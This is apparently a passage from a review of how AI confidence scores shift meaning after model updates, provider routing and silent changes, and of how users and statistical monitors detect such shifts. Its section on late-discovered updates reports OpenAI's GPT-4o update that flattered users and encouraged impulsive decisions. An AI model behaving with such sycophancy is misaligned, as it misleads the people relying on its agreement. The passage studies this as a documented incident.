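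*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows how much the scores of successive models can differ in scale. It covers five models, each fitted separately for a different period and each with its own calibration. Pooling the scores from all five periods gave an AUROC of 0.54 at the shortest forecast horizon, close to chance. Replacing each score with its percentile among that model's own validation scores raised the pooled AUROC to 0.88 without changing the order within each period. The models had ranked cases well, but on scales that didn't match. However, the events were very rare and the figures don't include the accuracy at each score, so we can't tell from them how much the meaning of a "90%" would have changed.

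A new architecture can change the scores more systematically. Guo and colleagues tested an older image classifier and a deeper, overconfident one. A developer who replaced the first with the second could truthfully announce fewer mistakes, but users who had learned that a score of 90% means 90% accuracy would now expect the model to be right more often than it is at that score.

Some changes in a scale are easier to relearn than others. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied language models that grade research proposals, before and after an update. These are grades rather than confidence scores, but both are numbers that people learn to interpret. Zhang and Yang describe a grade as

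grade = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the model's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, *w* is the weight it gives each criterion, *b* is an overall offset, and *g* turns the total into a grade. If only *b* changes, all the totals shift by the same amount and the proposals keep their order, so one conversion table translates old grades into new ones. If the weights change, some proposals swap places. No conversion table can handle that, because two proposals with the same old grade may now have different ones. If *g* flattens, almost everything gets the same grade.

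The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly shifted grades by a constant amount, making them about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same grade, although it still wrote a tailored comment on each. Its predecessor had spread its grades more widely, and the update changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. The grades didn't bunch together like this in code reviews, so someone who had checked the new version only on code would have missed the problem.

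If an update shifted every score by the same amount, a bookkeeper could adjust by learning one new rule, such as taking ten points off each score. If it changed how her receipts ranked by score, she would have to relearn how accurate the system is at each score. If it gave almost every receipt 90%, the score would no longer help her decide which ones to check.

### Further training of language models

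Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to give useful answers, a stage called post-training. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, conclude that models are often well calibrated after the first stage and that post-training makes their calibration worse. They blame training methods that reward a single best answer, including those that give full reward for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

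Training that rewards only right answers distorts a model's confidence. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 60%. If it picks its answers at random with those probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time. The training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Anyone who uses that probability as a confidence score now sees nearly 100% where they used to see 60%. A percentage that the model states in words may not change in the same way, because the model generates it as a separate piece of text.

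Developers can repeat post-training after a model is released. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, each involving new post-training. Any of these updates could have moved the reliability curve in either direction, since developers can also train for better calibration, as in the *CALIBER* experiments.

It is hard to find out whether an update changed what a model's confidence scores mean. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, which showed that the model was better calibrated before post-training than after it. According to Hu and colleagues, no major model release between then and November 2026 explicitly evaluated calibration. Users of commercial models therefore have no published series of curves to check whether a 90% score means the same thing from one version to the next. Outside researchers have tested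 individual versions, as Kale did with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but comparing two companies' models doesn't show how either changed over time.

Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite a study of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which the larger ones were no better calibrated when generating text. Terranova and colleagues did find better calibration in larger models when they measured confidence in multiple-choice answers, which is closer to what the bookkeeper sees. Neither study compared successive versions of one model.

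*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compares successive versions of a model, although it uses "calibration" to mean how well a model reproduces human survey results. The newest of three releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the direction of the human result in 10 of 14 test pairs, compared with 13 for each older release. That gap is too small to rank the versions, but the results don't support the idea that each release improves on the last.

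### Changes in serving and routing

A company can change what users get without changing the model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to the system prompt (standing instructions the company gives the model), safety filters, search tools and the amount of computing allowed per answer. Companies may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can alter the answers. Only one of the seven hosting services Abraham and Bucknall examined published the precision it used for each model.

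Routing is the change whose effect on a confidence score is easiest to calculate. Suppose the bookkeeper's provider runs two models. The expensive one scores its answers at 90% for 50 of every 100 receipts, and 45 of those answers are right. The cheap one does so for 80 of every 100, and only 60 of those answers (75%) are right. At first, the expensive model handles every receipt.

Then the provider starts sending half of the receipts to the cheap model. Out of 200 receipts, 130 now get a score of 90%, and 105 of those answers (81%) are right. The cheap model handles half of the receipts but produces 62% of the 90% scores. If the provider raises the cheap model's share to 70%, accuracy at that score falls to 78%, below the bookkeeper's threshold of 80%. Accepting those answers now costs her money, even though neither model has changed. She can't separate the answers by model unless the provider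 shows which one answered. None of the nine AI providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample reported this in its responses to software developers.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Developers call DeepSeek's model by the name "deepseek-chat", which didn't change through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine providers documented a way to stay on one dated version, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. None of the seven that ran a chatbot disclosed the exact version behind it. Abraham and Bucknall relied on a single rater, with a second researcher checking the evidence, and they could only assess what companies made public. Outsiders may also have trouble running their own tests, because six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way.

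DeepSeek recorded its releases in public notes, so Abraham and Bucknall would not call those updates silent. But someone using a bookkeeping product built on "deepseek-chat" would have had no particular reason to read the notes.

### Updates that users learned of late

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-4 from a few months apart and found that its behaviour had changed substantially. Since then, companies have published their own accounts of updates that went wrong.

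OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept such behaviour in check. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the results of standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April. It admits that it didn't proactively announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

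This case concerned the quality and tone of answers. OpenAI published no confidence figures, but Hu and colleagues treat such sycophancy as a form of miscalibration, in which the model overestimates how likely the user is to be right. A user who took the model's agreement as evidence would have been misled, but nobody measured by how much.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It explained this change to users in a message inside the product. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On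 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and one of its broader tests later showed that this reduced performance by 3%.

Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. It had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first couldn't tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company denied that it had lacked transparency and pointed to its published account.

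This case also concerned quality. If shorter reasoning made the answers less accurate without making the assistant less confident, the reliability curve dropped, but Anthropic's account has no data on that. Anthropic couldn't have given advance notice of the bug because it didn't know it had made the change, and it took over a week to find the cause.

### When a repair misleads

An update that corrects the scores can also mislead users. The bookkeeper, for example, kept refusing answers scored at 90% after the developers had fixed the system's overconfidence. How much she misjudges other scores depends on how the fix works. Before the fix, answers scored at 90% were right 70% of the time. The log-odds of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and those of 70% are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the score's log-odds were 2.59 times what they should have been. This example assumes that the same factor applied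 at every score and that she had learned to discount them all accordingly.

The developers then divide all log-odds by 2.59, so an answer that used to get 90% now gets 70%. Answers scored at 70% are right 70% of the time. But nobody tells the bookkeeper, so she keeps applying her old discount.

| Score shown | Accuracy she expects, from before the repair | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
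| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 63% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 99% | 85% | 99% |

She now discounts scores that the developers have already lowered to match the system's accuracy. Before the update, when a receipt showed 90%, she expected 70% accuracy, which was correct. The same receipt with the same answer now shows 70%, and she expects 58%. When the repaired system shows 90%, she still expects 70%, which is now 20 points too low.

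She needs 80% accuracy, which the old system reached only when it showed about 97%, so she learned to accept only receipts that scored at least that high. After the repair, she should accept any receipt that scores 80% or more. If she keeps to her old rule, she will do every receipt that scores between 80% and 97% by hand, and give up 2 cents on each one scored at 90% and 3 cents on each one scored at 95%.

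The repair hurts the user who had learned how the system behaved, but it helps a new colleague who takes the scores at face value. Before the repair, he lost 2 cents on every 90% answer he accepted. After it, he reads the scores correctly without having learned anything.

Fixing an underconfident system creates the opposite danger, that users will trust its answers too much. If answers scored at 70% used to be right 90% of the time, the bookkeeper will have learned to accept them. Once the developers have corrected the scores so that these answers are right 70% of the time, she loses an average of 2 cents on each one she accepts.

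### The compatibility score

Developers who want to preserve what users have learned need a way to measure how much an update disrupts it. Bansal and colleagues proposed one in 2019 and also published a shorter version of the work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They were thinking of users who learn which cases they can trust a system with. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, written by members of the team for a general audience, gives the example of a doctor who relies on a model for her older patients, where it has been 95% accurate. An update raises its accuracy over all patients to 98% but introduces new mistakes on older ones, and the doctor continues to trust it with those patients.

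The compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ 1[*h*₁(*x*) = *y*] × 1[*h*₂(*x*) = *y*] / Σ 1[*h*₁(*x*) = *y*].

Here *h*₁ is the old version, *h*₂ the new one, *x* a case and *y* its right answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all test cases. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one 85. If the new version also gets those 80 right, the compatibility score is 100%. If its 15 mistakes all fall on cases that the old version got right, it gets only 65 of the 80 right and the score is 81%. In an experiment with an update from 80% to 85% accuracy, Bansal and colleagues found that people performed worse with the more accurate system when the update was incompatible.

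Ordinary retraining can be much less compatible than that. The researchers trained models for several high-stakes tasks, then retrained them on more data. Performance improved, but the retrained logistic regression model for predicting deaths in hospital was right on only 40% of the cases that the old version had got right.

That figure means the new version must have been wrong on 60% of the cases that the old one got right. If the old one was right on more than 62.5% of all cases, the new one's overall accuracy must have been lower. The update could still appear to be an improvement because the researchers plotted performance as AUROC, which ignores the cut-off between a prediction of death and one of survival. A model can rank patients better while its scores shift relative to the cut-off, so that many predictions flip. A low compatibility score can therefore be a sign that the scale of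 the model's scores has changed.

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, which they call dissonance. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, write it as

*D* = 1[*h*₁(*x*) = *y*] × *L*(*x*, *h*₂),

where *L* is the usual training loss, a number that is larger the less probability the new version gives to the right answer. The penalty applies only if the old version got the case right. The new version is then trained to minimise

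(1 − λ) × *L* + λ × *D*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compatibility matters. Adding up the weights makes the effect clearer. A case that the old version got right counts with a weight of (1 − λ) + λ = 1, and a case that it got wrong counts with a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the old version's mistakes count half as much as its successes. At λ = 1 they don't count at all, and the new version has no incentive to correct them.

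This is why making an update more compatible reduces its accuracy. Bansal and colleagues plotted performance against compatibility for three real-world domains. The curves were generally flat over their first half, so developers could make an update more compatible without losing much performance. Beyond that, performance fell faster.

Martinez and colleagues tried to improve the same trade-off by giving extra weight to the kinds of cases a particular user meets. This improved the trade-off by around 20% on average in experiments that included predicting whether students would answer questions correctly. Of the ten students in that experiment, one saw an improvement of over 300%, while three saw a slightly worse trade-off. The method assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones.

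### Full compatibility with a different "90%"

The compatibility score compares right and wrong answers and ignores confidence, so it can miss a large change in what a confidence score means. The repair described earlier divides all log-odds by the same number, which never changes which of two answers the model prefers. Every right answer stays right, and the compatibility score is 100%. Yet the bookkeeper's expectation at a confidence score of 90% was correct before the repair and 20 points wrong after it. More flexible repairs pose the same problem. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which adjusts the probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases and can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores.

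A retrained model can also be fully compatible and more accurate but worse for the user. Suppose the old version scored 50 receipts at 90% and got 45 right, and scored another 50 at 60% and got 30 right. The new version keeps all 75 right answers and adds three more, so its compatibility score is 100% and overall accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. But it now scores 90 of the receipts at 90% and gets 70 right, and scores the other ten at 60% and gets eight right. Accuracy at a score of 90% has fallen from 90% to 78%. The bookkeeper accepts every answer with that score, so her result on these hundred receipts goes from a gain of 100 cents to a loss of 40.

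The compatibility score can also drop when the meaning of the confidence score hasn't changed. If both versions give 90% confidence on the same 100 cases and get 90 right, but make entirely different mistakes, the compatibility score is 89%. Someone who relies only on the confidence score has nothing to relearn, but a doctor who had learned which patients the old version got wrong could no longer rely on that knowledge.

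The dissonance penalty can even distort the scores by itself. Take cases that look alike to the new version, on which the old version's answer is right with probability *p*. Suppose *L* is the standard log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and there are two possible answers. Since the cases on which the old version was right have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 1 − λ, the probability *q* that minimises the weighted loss satisfies

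*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / (1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5, this doubles the odds of the old version's answer. If that answer is right 70% of the time, the new version scores it at 82%. If the old answer is right only 20% of the time, the new version correctly switches to the alternative, which is right 80% of the time, but scores it at 67%. So the new version is overconfident when it agrees with the old one and underconfident when it disagrees. Temperature scaling can't fix both errors, because it moves all scores away from 50% or all of them towards it. A real model won't reach this minimum exactly, but the penalty pushes it in that direction.

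A measure that covered confidence would have to compare the old and new reliability curves. One could take the ECE formula and replace the average score in each bin with the old version's accuracy there:

Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |*new accuracy_b* − *old accuracy_b*|,

with the sum running over the new version's answers. For the bolder system above, the gap is 12 points for the 90 receipts scored at 90% and 20 points for the ten scored at 60%, an average of 13 points. This is the average error of a user who knew the old version perfectly and has noticed nothing.

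Later work on compatible updates has mostly continued to study models' answers rather than their confidence scores. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) uses only each model's most likely answer, on the grounds that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are unreliable. It notes that its method could be adapted to use probabilities.

Berlin's method, by contrast, is designed to keep the scores themselves stable. It ties each score to a fixed false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that would set off an alert if that score were the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 always corresponds to a rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. After each retraining, the developers run the new model on harmless cases and adjust its raw scores to fit these rates. A security team can then keep a rule such as blocking everything above 0.5, even though the model has changed.

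On a set of card transactions, the method came close to its targets. Of the harmless transactions held back for testing, 1.023% scored above 0.3 and 0.1005% above 0.5. But Berlin tested only one model on one split of the data, not a series of retrained models. The method also needs about 64,000 harmless cases to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value.

The chance that an alert is right can change even when the false-positive rate stays fixed. In Berlin's data, 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and the model caught 83% of them at a threshold of 0.5. Out of a million transactions, it would produce about 1,430 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so an alert is right 59% of the time. With the same false-positive rate, a retrained model that caught 95% of the fraud would still produce 1,000 false alerts at that threshold, but an alert would be right 62% of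 the time. If fraud became half as common, an alert from the original model would be right only 42% of the time. In each case, the analysts' workload from false alarms would stay the same, but they would have to relearn how much to trust an alert.

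## How many outcomes it takes to detect an unannounced change

After a silent update, the bookkeeper's only evidence of the change may be how often the answers turn out to be right. Noticing the change this way takes time, because even a system that is right nine times in ten sometimes makes several errors close together. Probability theory gives the number of outcomes an ideal observer would need, and psychologists have measured how people compare with that observer. Their experiments used coloured balls, rings and simple predictions, not AI systems, so they are indirect evidence about confidence scores.

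### What one outcome is worth

Suppose an ideal observer knows that answers scored at 90% used to be right 90% of the time, and wants to know whether they are now right only 70% of the time. A wrong answer has a probability of 30% if the change has happened and 10% if it hasn't, so it is three times as likely after a change. A right answer is 0.78 times as likely. The ratios for successive outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add up:

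- each right answer adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 to the evidence for a change
- each wrong answer adds ln(0.3/0.1) = +1.10.

Each wrong answer adds 1.10 to the evidence of a change and each right answer subtracts 0.25, so it takes more than four right answers to cancel one wrong one. After the change, three answers in ten are wrong, so the evidence grows by an average of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154, per outcome.

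It takes about 20 outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a change, because ln 20 is 3.0 and each outcome adds 0.154 on average. If 14 answers are right and six wrong, as 70% accuracy would predict, the odds are about 22 to 1. But luck matters a lot with so few outcomes. About a quarter of the time, a system with 70% accuracy will give four or fewer wrong answers out of 20, and the odds will be no better than 1.5 to 1.

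These odds describe only the evidence from the outcomes. The observer's belief in a change should also depend on how likely it was beforehand. If she gave it a 5% chance, evidence of 20 to 1 raises that to about 51%. Evidence of 1,000 to 1, which takes about 45 outcomes, raises it to 98%.

Collecting twenty useful outcomes can take hundreds of decisions. If 30% of cases get a score of 90% and the user finds out what happened in a quarter of them, only 7.5% of decisions provide a useful outcome. She would need about 260 decisions to reach 20 to 1, and about 600 to reach 1,000 to 1. Some outcomes stay unknown because nobody checks an accepted answer, and others because the user rejected the advice and never learned whether it was right.

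The number of outcomes needed depends heavily on the size of the change. The table assumes the bookkeeper learns every outcome and keeps accepting answers until the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1.

| Accuracy at a score of 90% falls to | Outcomes for 20 to 1 | Outcomes for 1,000 to 1 | Her loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 245 | 565 | none |
| 80% | 67 | 156 | none |
| 75% | 32 | 75 | 75 cents |
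| 70% | 20 | 45 | 90 cents |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | about 80 cents |

The smallest falls in accuracy take by far the longest to detect, but they don't harm her, because accepting answers still benefits her or breaks even down to 80% accuracy. Among the harmful falls, larger ones cause a greater loss per answer, but she detects them sooner, so her total loss hardly varies. If she learns only a quarter of the outcomes, her total loss is four times as large.

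An improvement can take longer to detect than an equally large decline. If developers repair an overconfident system so that the accuracy of its 90% answers rises from 70% to 90%, the ideal observer needs about 26 outcomes to reach evidence of 20 to 1 and 59 to reach 1,000 to 1. Detection is slow because the best evidence of a repair is an absence of mistakes, and each right answer adds only a little.

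A run of mistakes is much stronger evidence. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with high scores. If accuracy at those scores had previously been 90%, five mistakes in a row would favor a fall to 70% over no change by 243 to 1. The participants therefore had good reason to become wary, although they lost money by staying wary afterwards.

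### Keeping watch without too many false alarms

The bookkeeper doesn't know when a change might come, so she has to keep watching, and each new outcome is a chance for bad luck to look like a change. Suppose someone tests a system's calibration every day and raises an alarm whenever the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that this person will almost certainly get false alarms within a year even if nothing changes. If the daily tests were independent, there would be about 18 false alarms in that year.

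The running total also has a problem, because a long good record would hide the change. While the system is still right 90% of the time, the total falls by an average of 0.116 per outcome. After a hundred such outcomes it stands at about −11.6. If accuracy then drops to 70%, the total takes about 76 outcomes to get back to zero.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

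new total = max(0, old total + evidence from the latest outcome).

The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. While accuracy is 90%, there are on average nine right answers for every wrong one, more than enough to bring the total back to zero. If accuracy falls to 70%, there are on average only 2.3, too few to stop the total from climbing.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) gives the version common in quality control, which subtracts the normal average and half of the smallest shift worth catching from each result. If the bookkeeper's error rate is normally 10% and the smallest shift worth catching is a rise to 30%, this version adds 0.8 for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.2 for each right one. Four right answers then cancel one wrong one, a ratio that is close to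 ideal and easy to tally on paper.

The threshold sets the balance between late alarms and false ones. These are approximate averages for a fall from 90% to 70%:

| Threshold | Outcomes from the change to the alarm | Outcomes between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 to 1 | 30 | over 1,000 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 45 | over 10,000 |

Making the threshold ten times stricter delays detection by about 15 outcomes but makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a threshold of about 1,000 to 1, even though 20 to 1 would be persuasive in a single test.

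A stricter threshold isn't always better, though. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a CUSUM monitor for clinical risk models that tracks whether a model serves patients on Medicaid or without insurance as well as it serves those with commercial insurance. In one group of patients, the strictest of three thresholds produced no false alarms. The paper warns that such a monitor can be so slow that a degraded model keeps scoring patients. Average delays also make a strict threshold look faster than it is, because they leave out runs in which the monitor never detected the change.

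CUSUM also has to be tuned to a particular drop in accuracy. If it is tuned to a fall from 90% to 70%, evidence of a change builds up, on average, only when accuracy is below about 81%. At 80%, it builds up so slowly that reaching 1,000 to 1 would take around 370 outcomes, compared with 156 for a rule tuned to 80%. The rule tuned to 70% suits the bookkeeper, who has no reason to react above 80%. Someone with a threshold of 85% would need a more sensitive rule and would have to accept slower alarms or more false ones.

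Franck and colleagues designed their chart to use outcomes at every score. They first recalibrate the model. For a network that told vehicles from animals in small photographs, this turned a 99% score for "vehicle" into a probability of about 66%. The chart then adds up evidence that the corrected scores have stopped matching the outcomes. It needs only the scores and outcomes, so a customer with no access to the model could use it.

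Including every score may not help the bookkeeper much. In the original example, half of her answers were scored 90%. Accuracy fell from 70% to 60% for answers scored 70% and stayed the same for those scored 50%. If she counted only the outcomes of answers scored 90%, she would need about 90 receipts in total, across all scores, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. If she counted every outcome, she would need about 83. Mistakes at high scores are rare when the system is working well, so they provide most of the evidence.

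Even a strict CUSUM rule will eventually raise a false alarm. Farran's monitor instead limits the probability of ever raising one, for instance to 5%. It checks for a change starting at any outcome and requires more evidence for later starts. At the 5% setting, evidence of 202,000 to 1 for a change that began at the hundredth outcome always triggers an alarm. An ideal observer would collect that much evidence in about 80 outcomes after accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Farran's monitor isn't given the new accuracy in advance, so it has to infer the pattern from the outcomes as they arrive.

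Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams of 5,000 cases, with changes starting halfway through. It detected changes about as reliably as the best existing methods, but it took substantially longer when a change affected only some kinds of input, for example if the bookkeeper's system got worse only on restaurant receipts.

The monitor raises an alarm only when the relation between predictions and outcomes changes, so constant miscalibration doesn't trigger it. This suits experienced users who already know, for example, that answers scored at 80% are right 70% of the time. They don't need an alarm about that, but they do need one if that accuracy rises to 90%. After an alarm, the monitor estimates when the change began, which the bookkeeper could use to decide how far back to recheck the receipts she accepted.

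### Do people notice in steps?

In *The Perception of Probability* (2014), Gallistel, Krishan and colleagues studied how people follow a changing probability. Ten people each watched 10,000 draws of coloured rings from a box on a screen. After every draw, they could move a slider to show what share of the rings in the box they thought were green. The researchers had told them that another box with a different share of green rings might sometimes replace the first without notice. Participants could press one button to report that the box had changed and another to take the report back.

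Participants typically left the slider alone for many draws, then moved it in one step. Their estimates were close to the true share, and they noticed large changes quickly. Large changes are also easier for an ideal observer to detect. After a drop from 90% to 50%, it takes about six draws for the evidence to favor a change by 20 to 1, compared with 67 after a drop from 90% to 80%.

Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people hold a hypothesis about the hidden share and replace it when the draws no longer fit. The rival view is that people adjust their expectation slightly after every draw. After a silent update, a bookkeeper who tests hypotheses would keep her old reading of the scores until the evidence against it became strong enough. One who adjusts continuously would start to lose confidence at the first mistake, though her decisions might not change until her expectation fell below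 80%.

In the 2014 experiment, the participants' estimates may have changed in steps because the hidden share did. Ricci and Gallistel later used a share that rose and fell smoothly and still found steps in the estimates, but only four people took part in that condition.

In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) tried to repeat that result with 30 people. Their participants were much less accurate, and some moved the slider almost continuously. The researchers then realised that, unlike the earlier experimenters, they had not told people that the share would or might change. The experiments that found steps had also required more effort to change an estimate.

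They tested both factors on 60 people, each of whom saw 2,000 draws. Half were told that the share might change. Half could keep their last estimate with one click but had to drag a slider to change it. For the rest, the slider followed the mouse, so changing the estimate took little more effort than keeping it.

| Condition | Average error | Average draws between changes of estimate |
|---|---|---|
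| Not told, easy to change | 28 points | 8 |
| Told, easy to change | 26 points | 5 |
| Not told, effort to change | 31 points | 40 |
| Told, effort to change | 16 points | 10 |

Only the people who knew about possible changes and had to make an effort to update gave the accurate, stepwise estimates that earlier studies had reported. A silent update is more like the third condition, because nobody tells the user that anything might change, and starting to check answers takes more work than continuing to accept them. People in that condition had the largest errors and went longest without changing their estimates, an average of 40 draws, although two people who hardly ever moved the slider raised that average considerably.

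Forsgren and colleagues attributed 13 to 20% of the error in this experiment to estimates that lagged behind the true share, and another 5 to 14% to people changing their estimates too rarely. Most of the error had other causes, so an AI user might notice a change and still misjudge the new accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about the mental process people use. In an earlier analysis, Forsgren and colleagues found that gradual learning combined with a threshold for changing the visible answer explained the published data better than hypothesis testing did. They now think people do both, tracking events as they happen and also holding beliefs about how the process works. In *Probability estimation*, a Psychonomic Society article about the experiments, they call the earlier conclusions "premature".

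Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, asked people to sort tilted ellipses into two categories and told them the right category after each one. The probability of each category jumped every 80 to 120 trials. This experiment did not settle the matter either, because two explanations fitted the results about equally well. People may have kept a running average of recent trials and leaned towards even odds, or they may have looked for sudden changes but had wrong beliefs about the task, such as how often changes came. Norton and colleagues preferred the running average because it is simpler.

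### System neglect

How strongly a person should react to a wrong answer depends on what the answer reveals about the system and how often the system changes. Massey and Wu proposed in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) that people pay too little attention to both, reacting mainly to the latest signals and only secondarily to the system that produces them. This tendency is called system neglect.

In the standard task, a computer draws balls from a bin that contains mostly red ones. Before each draw there is a fixed probability *q* that it switches for good to a bin with mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened. They know *q* and the mix of colours in both bins, so the right answer follows from Bayes' rule:

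new odds of a switch = *d* × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*),

where *d* is how many times as likely a blue ball is after the switch as before it. For a red ball, the formula divides by *d* instead of multiplying.

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, gave 30 people this task and estimated which values of *q* and *d* would explain their answers. On average, people treated a 1% chance of a switch as 3.7% and a 10% chance as 6.5%, which reduced a tenfold difference to less than twofold. They treated a *d* of 1.5 as about 2.0, a *d* of 3 as 2.3 and a *d* of 9 as 3.5.

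The same formula can describe an AI whose accuracy at some score may have fallen, with a wrong answer in place of a blue ball. For a fall from 90% to 70%, *d* is 3. The table shows the probability of a change after two wrong answers in a row, with no earlier evidence, and the probability that someone with the average distortions would estimate.

| Possible fall in accuracy | Chance of a change before each case | Correct probability | Probability with the average distortions |
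|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 90% to 70% | 1% | 11% | 23% |
| 90% to 70% | 10% | 59% | 36% |
| 95% to 55% | 10% | 92% | 54% |

System neglect thus predicts that users will over-react when the AI rarely changes and mistakes were already fairly common at that score, and under-react when the AI changes often and mistakes at that score used to be rare. The two middle rows differ only in how often the AI changes, and the user sees the same mistakes in both. More frequent changes should raise her estimate of the chance that the AI has changed from 11% to 59%, but under system neglect it would rise only from 23% to 36%.

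Even a 1% rate, which means one change every hundred cases on average, is very frequent for an AI product. If the bookkeeper processes thousands of receipts between updates, the true chance per receipt is far lower. If people overestimate such small chances too, they would be especially likely to give up on a sound system after a couple of mistakes. But this applies only to users who are considering whether the system has changed. Participants in the ball task knew that a switch could come, and the researchers asked them about it after every draw. A bookkeeper who assumes that her software stays the same may never consider a change.

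Experience helps only a little. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 rounds of ten draws. Each student always worked with the same values of *q* and *d*, and learned after each round whether and when the switch had happened. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for perfect use of Bayes' rule and $8.00 for answering 50% every time. The researchers made 48 pairwise comparisons of reactions in different systems, and 43 went in the direction that system neglect predicts. In the last four rounds, 40 of 48 still did.

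Li and colleagues show that people could produce this pattern simply by raising their estimate by a similar amount for every blue ball, whatever the system. The best amount was about 5 percentage points in one of the steadiest and noisiest systems and 58 in one of the most changeable and informative. Someone who always adds 25 points will overreact in the first and underreact in the second. The students learned little, and mostly where the balls were highly informative. AI users usually get less feedback than these students did, because nobody tells them afterwards when a silent update took place.

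They also have to work out the probabilities for themselves. In comments published with Wang and colleagues' paper, reviewers point out that participants were shown these as numbers on a screen, whereas people in most related experiments learned them by observation. The bookkeeper knows from experience roughly how often answers scored at 90% used to be right, but she probably has no figure for how often the developers change the model or how far accuracy might fall. The numbers in the table are therefore an extrapolation, and the direction of the errors is more reliable than their size.

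### Sudden jumps and slow drift

An update can change a score's meaning overnight, while a change in the population often takes months. But an update can also be rolled out gradually, and a new group of clients can arrive all at once. After a sudden change, earlier outcomes are misleading and the user should discard them quickly. During a gradual one, recent outcomes are somewhat more informative than older ones, so she should keep making small corrections to how she reads the scores.

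People can adapt to this difference, at least when they know which kind of change to expect. In two online experiments with 30 participants each, people predicted where the next beam from a star would land. The beam's average direction occasionally jumped in one experiment and drifted a little on every trial in the other. The instructions explained how the star behaved. The researchers measured how far people moved their prediction as a fraction of their last error.

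When the direction jumped, people largely ignored small errors but corrected most of a large one. When it drifted, people corrected small errors more readily and responded more evenly to errors of different sizes. All 30 people in the jump experiment behaved more like an ideal learner who expects jumps than one who expects drift. Only three of the 30 in the drift experiment behaved more like the one who expects jumps.

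This skill may not carry over well to AI scores. A single beam that lands far from its predicted position can reveal a jump. But an answer is only right or wrong, and answers given at 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten even if nothing has changed. The user therefore needs a run of outcomes to detect any change, and many more to tell whether it was sudden. She also has no instructions about whether to expect sudden changes.

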